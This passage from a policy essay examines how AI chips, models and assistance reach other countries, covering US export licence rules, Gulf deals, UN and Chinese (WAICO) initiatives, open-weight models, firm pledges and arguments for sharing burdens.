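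Recipients could also promise restraint, for example by agreeing not to resell chips, release stolen model weights or build certain dangerous systems. As in the pathogen agreements, the other side would be giving something in return for protection from a shared danger. But the promises would mainly be of interest to frontier states, which would then have to pay their firms to share or order them to. A country with no chips or model weights also has little ability to do the things it would be promising not to do. Its promise becomes valuable once it is about to receive the technology, so restraint makes more sense as a condition of sharing than as a way for the poorest countries to start the bargaining.

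## American AI chip licences: access in return for security promises

The United States already demands promises of restraint from buyers of its AI chips. Before granting an export licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, can ask who will use the chips and how well the buyer will guard them. The US government recognises no duty to share the technology. A licence permits a sale at whatever price the seller asks, and the bureau can refuse the buyer's next licence. Even so, these licences are the best working example of what recipients will promise in return for AI technology.

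The seller applies for the licence. If a company in Abu Dhabi wants Nvidia's chips, Nvidia or a distributor collects the company's promises and sends them to Washington. American law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

### Quotas for most of the world

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the number of AI chips that most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries with few restrictions. The bureau would normally refuse sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. All other countries, including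 Switzerland and Kenya, were in a middle group subject to quotas.

The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. For the middle group, the limits worked out as follows:

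| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | The buyer signs a statement |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | The bureau approves each application |
| Ordinary licences, with a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 | The government gives the United States security assurances |
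| Approved national operator | 5.06 billion per company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 | The operator meets security standards and its government has an arrangement with Washington |

A health ministry could easily have bought what it needed as a small order. A country that wanted a large data-centre industry needed approved operators, because the chips those operators installed did not count against the country's quota. One approved operator could eventually have installed more than six times as many chips as the rule allowed for a whole country that had no agreement. The quotas did not depend on population or need, so India and Malta had the same quota.

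American and allied cloud companies could also get approval to build in the middle group of countries. They could put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one of these countries and up to 25% in the whole group. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The security standards for operators grew out of an October 2024 programme that approved individual foreign data centres in advance (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator could have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies and had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. Its data centres had to meet a standard the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud data. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an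 alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator also had to count its chips twice a year and be able to show that they were still in the approved country.

In return for these promises, a country gained more capacity to use AI than to build it. An approved operator could run models for customers and sell access through an API. It could not train the most powerful closed models in middle-group countries without permission, and it could adapt an existing one only if this took no more than a quarter of the original training compute. The bureau would also normally refuse to let companies from the middle group receive the weights of such models. The rule did not restrict weights that a developer had already published.

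Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, were outside the trusted group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The bureau did not formally cancel the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies were unsure which provisions still applied.

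The quotas did not create a duty to share technology, since no company had to sell chips to anyone. But they were public, so a government could work out in advance what it would gain by accepting American terms.

### Gulf deals and matching investment

The Trump administration turned to separate deals. It had considerable leverage in the Gulf, where buyers had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023 and governments could afford very large data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to strengthen its protections against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to one Emirati and one Saudi company, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

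*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in China, says the Emirates also agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the Emirates' annual output. The investment is not simply payment for the chips, because the Emirates had announced it two months before the chip agreement.

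Requiring buyers to match their chip purchases with investment in the United States costs some recipients far more than others. Suppose a country buys $100 million of chips and must invest another $100 million. It still owns the investment, but if it has to borrow the money at 9% and the investment earns 5%, it loses $4 million a year. A Gulf wealth fund that was going to invest abroad anyway may lose nothing, while a low-income government would struggle to raise the second $100 million.

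The investment also does little to protect the chips, since a new data centre in Texas does not make chips in Abu Dhabi harder to steal. The condition's broader strategic purpose is to ensure that computing power in the United States grows at least as fast as the computing power it sells abroad. That may be a reasonable aim for the United States, but it is separate from security screening, and a country could pass every security check and still be unable to afford the investment.

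In March 2026 it emerged that the bureau was drafting a rule that would have extended this approach to the whole world. As Fudan University describes the leaked draft, the requirements would have depended on the size of the purchase:

| Size of purchase, in Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent | Likely terms |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Simplified treatment, probably with checks on the buyer |
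| More than 1,000 | Approval from the US government before the seller applies for a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI |

At $30,000 a chip, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion, so the investment condition would have affected only the largest projects, while the second tier would have affected many more. Saif Khan, a former US security official whom the analysis quotes, thought the draft could help prevent diversion. But because the rules applied to every country, he worried that the administration meant to use licences to bargain with allies rather than to protect security. The White House distanced itself from the draft, and the government withdrew it on 13 March, eight days after the first press reports.

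Three days later the Commerce Department invited proposals under the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales abroad. President Trump had ordered its creation in July 2025. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Some groups must cover the whole range and keep standard packages ready for sale. Others form for a single project and supply only the parts it needs. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments, and their exports must still comply with the chip rules.

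A health ministry without engineers would find a complete package much easier to buy than five separate products. The July 2025 order also directs agencies to support exports with loans and guarantees, which could help poorer buyers. But if a ministry bought its chips, model and applications together, replacing any of them later might be expensive. The programme gives countries no right to a package or to a particular price.

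### Chips for China, with American customers first

China, a frontier state short of compute, also buys American chips. Until January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused to license sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions on Nvidia's H200, which is newer than the H100 but no longer Nvidia's best chip, and on chips of similar or lower performance. The revision does not cover chips that China buys for data centres abroad, which the bureau would still normally refuse to license.

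The seller must promise that exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity that American customers need. For each type of chip, the total processing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 of one chip to American customers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China.

The January rule, which applies only to China, limits buyers there to chips that American customers can spare. A bill in Congress, the GAIN AI Act, would also make buyers of advanced chips in other foreign countries wait until American demand had been met. A technology-sharing duty would do the opposite, reserving some chips for recipient states even when richer customers wanted them.

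The government also takes a payment. The day before the January rule took effect, President Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips that stay in American data centres. The rule requires tests in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country on their way to China and are subject to the tariff. The tests serve a security purpose, because they confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but the tariff serves no such purpose.

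American critics thought the rule gave away too much. Fudan University's analysis cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, who argued that the bureau could hardly verify how China used the chips or where they went after delivery. If he is right, the promises attached to a licence provide much less security than they appear to.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

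Diversion occurs when someone the controls are meant to exclude gets a controlled chip or the use of one. Someone may ship the chip on to another country, or a distant customer may use it over the internet while it stays in its data centre. Remote access can be just as useful as having the chip for training a model.

American rules long treated selling a chip differently from renting out its computing power. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent one legally in Malaysia. In its new rule, the bureau takes a stricter view of some past rentals, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers its claims about their legality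 open to challenge.

An investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, put pressure on the government to act. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China as well. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and American agents later made on-site checks with Singapore's police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

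The new rule appeared on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets out two main controls. One applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sellers need a licence to supply such a data centre with advanced chips. If an existing data centre later takes on such customers, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

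The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or a smaller number of the newest chips. The bureau counts data centres that work as a single network together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work among them. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, such as those used by online shops.

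The embargo list also includes some of the world's poorest countries, such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, because of wars and arms controls that have little to do with AI. A health ministry there would probably not get a licence for advanced chips, but it could rent computing power below the threshold or use a model through an API.

The rule's other control requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, in southern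 Malaysia, without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

When the bureau cancelled the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the licence requirement for many other countries, including most of those in Africa. A clinic in Kenya, for example, no longer faces a quota, but it still needs the money to buy chips.

### What recipients promise and who checks

The terms now in force come mainly from the January and November rules. The detailed terms of the Gulf licences are not public.

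| Promise | Where it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who the customers are and who owns them | Data centres under the November rule; sales to China | The data centre and the seller make the checks, and the bureau can examine them |
| Protect the chips from theft | Sales to China | The seller describes the buyer's security to the bureau |
| Limit remote use | Data centres under the November rule; sales to China | The bureau decides on licences; for China, the seller gives it a list of planned remote users from eight countries and territories |
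| Not pass model weights to undisclosed users without permission | Cloud services on chips sold to China | The seller verifies this, through the buyer if necessary |
| Report on shipments | Sales to American-owned companies in the five named countries | The companies involved report to the bureau |

The January rule requires an independent check only of the chips themselves. A laboratory based in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, tests a sample from each shipment but does not visit the buyer. For everything else, the bureau says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant promises by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

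The Diffusion Rule had a stronger system for approved operators. An accredited outside assessor would have certified their security every year, and the bureau could have inspected their records and sites. This would have cost operators more but would also have given honest ones some proof of their good conduct. Under the current rules, a Malaysian data centre may have excellent security and still need a licence because of the country it is in.

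Promises about model weights are especially hard to check because someone can copy weights without moving a chip. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to any country. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule abolished this control, so the current promise covers only models trained on chips that the bureau licenses for China. Companies still have commercial reasons to protect their weights.

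Recipient governments make few formal promises under the November rule, but they may suffer if companies break theirs. The bureau threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its system. Governments therefore have good reason to police the data centres in their countries. This pressure also raises wider problems for enforcement.

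### The American case

The case for these terms rests partly on the bureau's argument that powerful chips can help a hostile state develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. If that risk justifies banning chip sales to a particular company, it is hard to see why the same company should be free to rent thousands of the chips in a neighbouring country. Customer checks are also a fairly modest demand, since a data centre needs to know who its large customers are to bill them.

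The other part is commercial. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants American technology to spread worldwide for legitimate uses. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Countries that build on American chips also tend to adopt American software, which makes them less likely to switch to a Chinese supplier. A complete ban would encourage others to develop substitutes. The United States therefore has a reason to sell even without a duty to do so, which benefits recipients.

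The two aims conflict over China. Ten months after the bureau opened the way for Chinese companies to buy H200s at home, it tightened the rules on their use of American chips abroad. This is partly because data centres in Southeast Asia can hold newer and faster chips than China may buy. But a government concerned only with security would probably not have started allowing H200 sales to China while admitting that advanced computing could threaten its security. The terms reflect American companies' interest in selling chips as well as officials' security concerns.

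### The recipients' case

Malaysia has had to deal with most of these changes. Investors have put nearly $100 billion into its data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Projects that depend on Chinese customers are now at risk.

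In less than two years, Malaysia went from free access to a planned quota, back to free access, and then to a licence requirement, with a draft global rule in between. A data centre can take two years to build and should run for many more, so its owner cannot easily plan around rules that change this often. The bureau issued the November rule without first asking for comments. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that governments often reserve this fast procedure for emergencies. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

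Three days before the rule appeared, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). This suggests that uncertainty about new controls can hold up investment even before they are published. Lenders may resume once they understand the terms, so this is not yet evidence of lasting damage.

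Washington could have given Malaysia some warning, because Malaysia was already cooperating. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for the export of American AI chips from its territory, and by November 2026 it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Washington still included it on the list of five countries. Washington may have judged that the controls worked badly, but a recipient that tightens its rules and loses access anyway has less reason to tighten them further.

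Two days after the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply. He was also still asking Washington how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve other companies (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government would notify 117 approved projects once it was officially informed of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It later began preparing to warn operators about companies on American blacklists (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

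On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He has a point about unequal treatment. The United States can punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. That is a reason to check foreign companies more carefully, but it does not explain why every non-American buyer in five countries needs a licence, however good its record. Malaysia's objection may make little practical difference, though, because the seller still needs American permission to ship the chips.

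Fudan University's analysis makes a broader complaint about dependence, arguing that inspections and demands for customer data could turn a foreign data centre into an American "enclave". It was written about the withdrawn draft and relied on guesses about some of the terms, and Chinese academics may be more inclined than most to see American controls this way. The concern still applies to the November rule, under which the owner of a Malaysian data centre may need the US government's permission to take on a large Chinese customer, even if it bought its chips years earlier.

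Operators that want American chips also pay for their own security guards, checks and paperwork on top of the market price, and no fund like the ozone treaty's covers the extra cost. A rich operator can afford this, and some of the security protects the operator too. For a small company in a poor country, the same fixed costs might take up much of the budget for chips. A fairer agreement could link such safeguards to reliable access and help pay for them.

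A recipient that dislikes these terms can turn to China, but China has few chips to spare. It can offer more through models that anyone can download and training for foreign officials.

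## The UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization: offers of AI assistance

China makes some of these offers at the UN and others through a new organisation in Shanghai. The UN has its own plans, and frontier firms also promise help directly. All this help is voluntary. A health ministry that accepts it will usually face fewer conditions than a buyer of licensed American chips, but it has no right to complain if the help is small or stops.

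### The UN's search for money

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese one on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment to use a technology. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the Chinese text, and both resolutions passed without a vote. The Chinese resolution encourages international help with training, research and infrastructure. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which China can cite against American chip controls. The United States could accept this without giving up much, because the resolution is not binding and sets no funding amounts or deadlines.

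The idea of a fund came from a group of 39 experts whom António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had appointed to advise him. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. They proposed a global fund that would accept money and contributions in kind, and use them to provide resources such as shared computing power, datasets and testing tools. The fund would "put a floor under the AI divide" by securing a minimum for every country, without trying to make them all equal. A health ministry might get enough computing time to adapt an existing model to a local language, but far too little to train a frontier model.

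In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked Guterres for "voluntary financing options" instead of agreeing to create the fund. His report the following year suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The comparison is fair for the very largest companies, but donors may prefer to compare the sum with what they pay elsewhere. It is more than four times the $695 million agreed for 2027 to 2029 under the ozone treaty, which obliges donors to contribute.

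Five months later there was still no fund. Guterres told an audience in Shanghai in July that the UN would soon propose a specific one, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). More than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, he said, but joining a network costs a government much less than contributing to a fund.

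Donors have funded at least one similar venture outside the UN. Current AI, a partnership that supports AI projects in the public interest, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, which is 16% of the $2.5 billion it aims to raise over five years. Its work is not limited to poor countries.

Recipients may also struggle to spend what they receive. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian foreign-affairs magazine *India's World*, reports that India set aside 20 billion rupees for AI in the year to March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion, or 19%. Most countries the UN fund would serve have far fewer engineers and officials than India.

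### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN has made more progress in giving countries a place to talk. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts through its resolution *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025, Russian edition). The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027.

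Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, including the 118 countries that the advisers found to be in none of the seven initiatives. Companies, researchers and campaign groups can also contribute. The agenda covers gaps in AI capacity as well as safety, human rights and open models. But the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so it cannot oblige anyone to share technology or pay for it. A developing country can use the Dialogue to explain what it needs and find allies for a later negotiation.

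Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A UN fund could operate without American support, but it would probably have to buy American chips and models at the prices and on the terms their owners set.

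### What members of the Shanghai organisation owe

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body. It is therefore not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the ceremony.

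SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by a European office in Beijing that tracks Chinese standards, lists 37 members, including eight that signed late. Among them are Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Ethiopia. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, but their populations add up to about 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. India did not join. Four months after Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil joined, the United States put all three on its list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion, though nothing suggests that their membership was the reason.

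According to SESEC's account of the agreement, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The organisation has three priorities: building capacity in developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, adds aligning technical standards and supporting open-source software.

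SESEC and RCC describe no duty on any member to supply technology, open its market or pay a set share of the costs. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, wrote in August that "little is known" about the organisation's funding. As founder and host, China presumably expects to pay much of the cost at first.

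The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, shows why recipients should want to know more. China subscribed nearly $30 billion of the bank's capital and has about 26% of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Other members can see both figures and weigh China's contribution against its voting power. If China voluntarily pays for most of WAICO's work, it can influence the programme whatever the Council's voting rules, by declining to fund projects it dislikes.

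The organisation is also still being set up. On 6 November 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members. The other 37 had therefore only signed the agreement when China ratified it.

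### Five thousand training places

The firmest offers at the Shanghai meeting came from China alone. In a speech reprinted in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system.

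If 5,000 places were shared equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. Assuming a place costs $10,000, the whole offer would cost $50 million, less than 2% of what Guterres wants for the UN fund. Training eight well-chosen officials a year could still help a small health ministry a great deal, especially if they learned to test and buy AI systems. A few days of lectures on Chinese products would help much less. The promise specifies the number of places but not the length or content of the courses.

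The weather system may be the most useful part of the offer. A warning before a flood can save lives even in a country with few AI engineers, and it is easy to check whether 30 countries are using the system. However, recipients would get a finished service and would depend on China to maintain it unless the offer included the means to run it independently.

Like the donors in the WTO's patent talks, China was reluctant to impose duties on its companies. The chair's statement from the meeting encourages sharing research and technical experience, but on the basis of "sound intellectual property protection" and with respect for "the independent choices of enterprises".

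### What a country gets from a downloadable model

Chinese companies' largest contribution so far is the model weights they publish. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI let anyone download capable models, and developers can use many of them commercially without paying. India's World cites industry executives who say these models can cut the cost of running an application to about a tenth. It also reports that in the last week of June 2026, Chinese models on the marketplace OpenRouter processed 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 78% more than American models. The OpenRouter figures exclude customers who buy directly from American firms and copies that people run on their own machines, so they don't measure the whole market.

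A health ministry with a published model can adapt it and keep patient records in the country. If it prefers to rent the model, several cloud companies can offer it and compete on price. Nobody can switch off a copy that the ministry runs itself. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to India's World. A ministry that relied on either model through an API could have lost access overnight.

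It still needs something to run the model on. The storage that the weights require is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to give bytes. With four bits per parameter, chips with 141 gigabytes of memory and an assumed price of $30,000 each, the minimum works out as follows:

| Parameters | Size of the weights | Chips needed to hold them | Cost of the chips |
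|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | $30,000 |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | 2 | $60,000 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 | $120,000 |

The smallest of these models would also fit on a good gaming computer. For the largest, the ministry would probably buy a server with eight chips, because the model needs extra memory for each nurse using it. The chips would cost $240,000, and the ministry would also have to pay for electricity, a spare machine and engineers' salaries. Many governments could afford this, but a single clinic could not. Engineers may be harder to find than the money, and a free download usually comes without technical support.

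The ministry also becomes responsible for safety. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models have proved easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. In September 2025 a US government testing centre, CAISI, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants the world to buy American AI, and the models are now old. But a ministry that plans to connect any downloaded model to patient records would need to run such tests or pay someone else to run them.

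The developers gain too. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted by CEIAS, sees published weights as a way for Chinese companies to win users quickly and take customers and pricing power from American rivals. Programmers who learn to work with one company's models may later buy its cloud services. But she argues that a company can't charge much for something anyone can run, so many Chinese developers make little profit despite their technical success.

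Publishing a model is very useful to recipients but does not oblige the developer to publish the next one, so recipients should not count on further releases. A developer that needs more revenue can keep its best models private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. Countries would keep the versions they had downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

### Shared control over transfers

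Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can control who uses them. An American chip licence, by contrast, leaves the decision to one government. A study from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation best known for its yearly summit in Wuzhen, proposes a controlled multilateral mechanism for technology transfer. With such a mechanism, a group of states would do the security screening under common rules.

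The International Atomic Energy Agency's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, funded by about $150 million in voluntary contributions, offers a precedent. A member state can buy from the reserve if it cannot get fuel on the market and meets conditions fixed in advance, including inspections. An AI version could hold chips in a shared data centre and lend computing time to countries that accepted its safeguards. A health ministry would know beforehand how to qualify, and a dispute with the United States or China would not automatically end its access.

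Such a mechanism would matter most for chips and for models whose weights are secret, and American firms hold most of both. The United States would have to give other countries a say in decisions that it now makes alone and can change within days, and it has shown no interest in doing so. China would give up less by supporting the idea, because it has few chips to contribute and its companies already publish many of their models.

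### Promises from firms

Frontier firms can act faster than any of these bodies. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding, technology and technical help to bring AI to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic if they reach all 1,000, but part of it is in kind, and the value of that part depends on how much of it the clinics can use. It is too early to judge delivery, since the deadline is more than a year away, but outsiders will be able to check it by counting the clinics reached.

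Microsoft's training promise in India has a longer record. In January 2025 the company said it would teach AI skills to 10 million people there by 2030. In December it reported that it had trained 5.6 million, and it doubled the target to 20 million. These are the company's own figures, and they do not measure how much people learned or whether they found better work. By its count, Microsoft reached over a thousand times as many people in India in a year as China plans to train worldwide in five years. The two programs are hard to compare, because Microsoft offers mass instruction while China offers a small number of places for people whom governments may choose.

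Microsoft announced $17.5 billion of investment in India at the same time. This money pays for data centres and other operations from which the company expects a return, so adding it to the value of the training would be misleading. India gets more computing capacity within its borders, but Microsoft owns it and sets the prices. Poorer countries with fewer potential customers are unlikely to attract investment on that scale.

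### Quick help, influence and a say in the rules

The best argument for voluntary offers is that they can start now. A treaty with firm duties could take years to negotiate, and the technology would have changed by the time it took effect. Governments can also refuse an offer that does not suit them. India's World reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said in Shanghai that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities. Blablová adds that changeable American policy may make China look like the more predictable partner.

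Critics of WAICO think that China wants influence in return. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, told CEIAS that organisations shape accepted practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information seem normal, and that its members will then promote the same approach elsewhere. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. WAICO has barely begun to work, so it is too early to tell. Its training courses will be an early test, since officials who learn to compare suppliers are harder to influence than those who learn to use only one.

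The United States has similar aims. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in New Delhi that his government wanted "the world" to use "the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips upwards, and its exports programme offers loans to help buyers do so. The fact that both countries seek influence is a good reason to avoid depending on either, but a poor one for refusing help from one and accepting it from the other. A government can avoid such dependence by keeping its data in a portable form and choosing software that works with several models.

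Many developing countries want help from both sides and more say over the terms. Caixin Global reports that at the Shanghai meeting, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional WAICO office. India sent officials to the meeting but did not join WAICO, although Indian companies already use Chinese models to save money. By staying out, India avoids supporting a rival's project but gives up a seat on the Council, which may decide which technical standards to promote.

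A government's consent may not be enough for the people the technology affects. Caster criticises China for preferring bodies in which only states decide over bodies that also include companies, researchers and campaign groups. For example, a health ministry might agree to give patient records to a foreign firm in return for a free model, and the patients might never hear of it. Patients' groups could raise this at the UN's Global Dialogue, where they can speak but not make decisions. SESEC describes WAICO's observers as states and intergovernmental organisations, so a patients' group would probably have to persuade its government to speak for it there.

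## Who should carry more, and how the shares could be worked out

China, the UN's donors and the frontier firms each decide how much AI assistance to give. If sharing became a duty, the parties would need reasons why some should give more than others, and a rule for working out the amounts. Philosophers have argued about both for decades in the debate over climate change. Six arguments, several of them from that debate, could support a heavier duty for frontier states or firms, though some fit AI better than others.

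### Ability to pay

When parties with very unequal wealth must all contribute to a common project, it seems that the richest should normally contribute the most. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Shue tests this principle against the rival idea that everyone should pay the same percentage. If three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year and each pays a third, the first two still have $6,000 and $2,000, but the third has $600 left in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an approach in international law that similarly ties a state's legal duties to its capabilities.

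Shue's principle divides costs among parties that already owe something, but it does not establish that they owe it, and no state has yet accepted a binding duty to help spread AI. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, tries to establish such a duty for climate damage that nobody alive today caused. Either the rich pay for the damage, the poor pay for it, or nobody acts and the victims suffer. In every case someone bears a burden they did not create, and the rich can bear it without giving up anything important. But if nobody pays for the health ministry's model, the ministry misses an improvement but is no worse off than before. Caney's reasoning therefore applies to AI only as far as people badly need what it can provide.

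The usual objection is that charging people more when they earn more discourages them from earning more. A frontier firm that expected to lose much of its gains might invest less in research. Shue answers that people need some incentive to produce more, but not an unlimited one, and that only evidence can show how much is enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, although it had made a net loss of almost $42 billion the year before. Investors who finance losses of that size must expect very large gains, so a charge of 1% or 2% would probably deter few of them. A charge of 30% might deter many, especially if a rival in another country paid nothing.

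### Basic need, at home and abroad

Shue also argues from need. Some people have too little for a decent life, others have far more than enough, and the world has enough resources to bring everyone up to a minimum while still leaving some much richer than others. He concludes that it is unfair not to guarantee the minimum in those circumstances. The duty ends once everyone has reached the minimum, so it would not oblige anyone to equalise access to AI.

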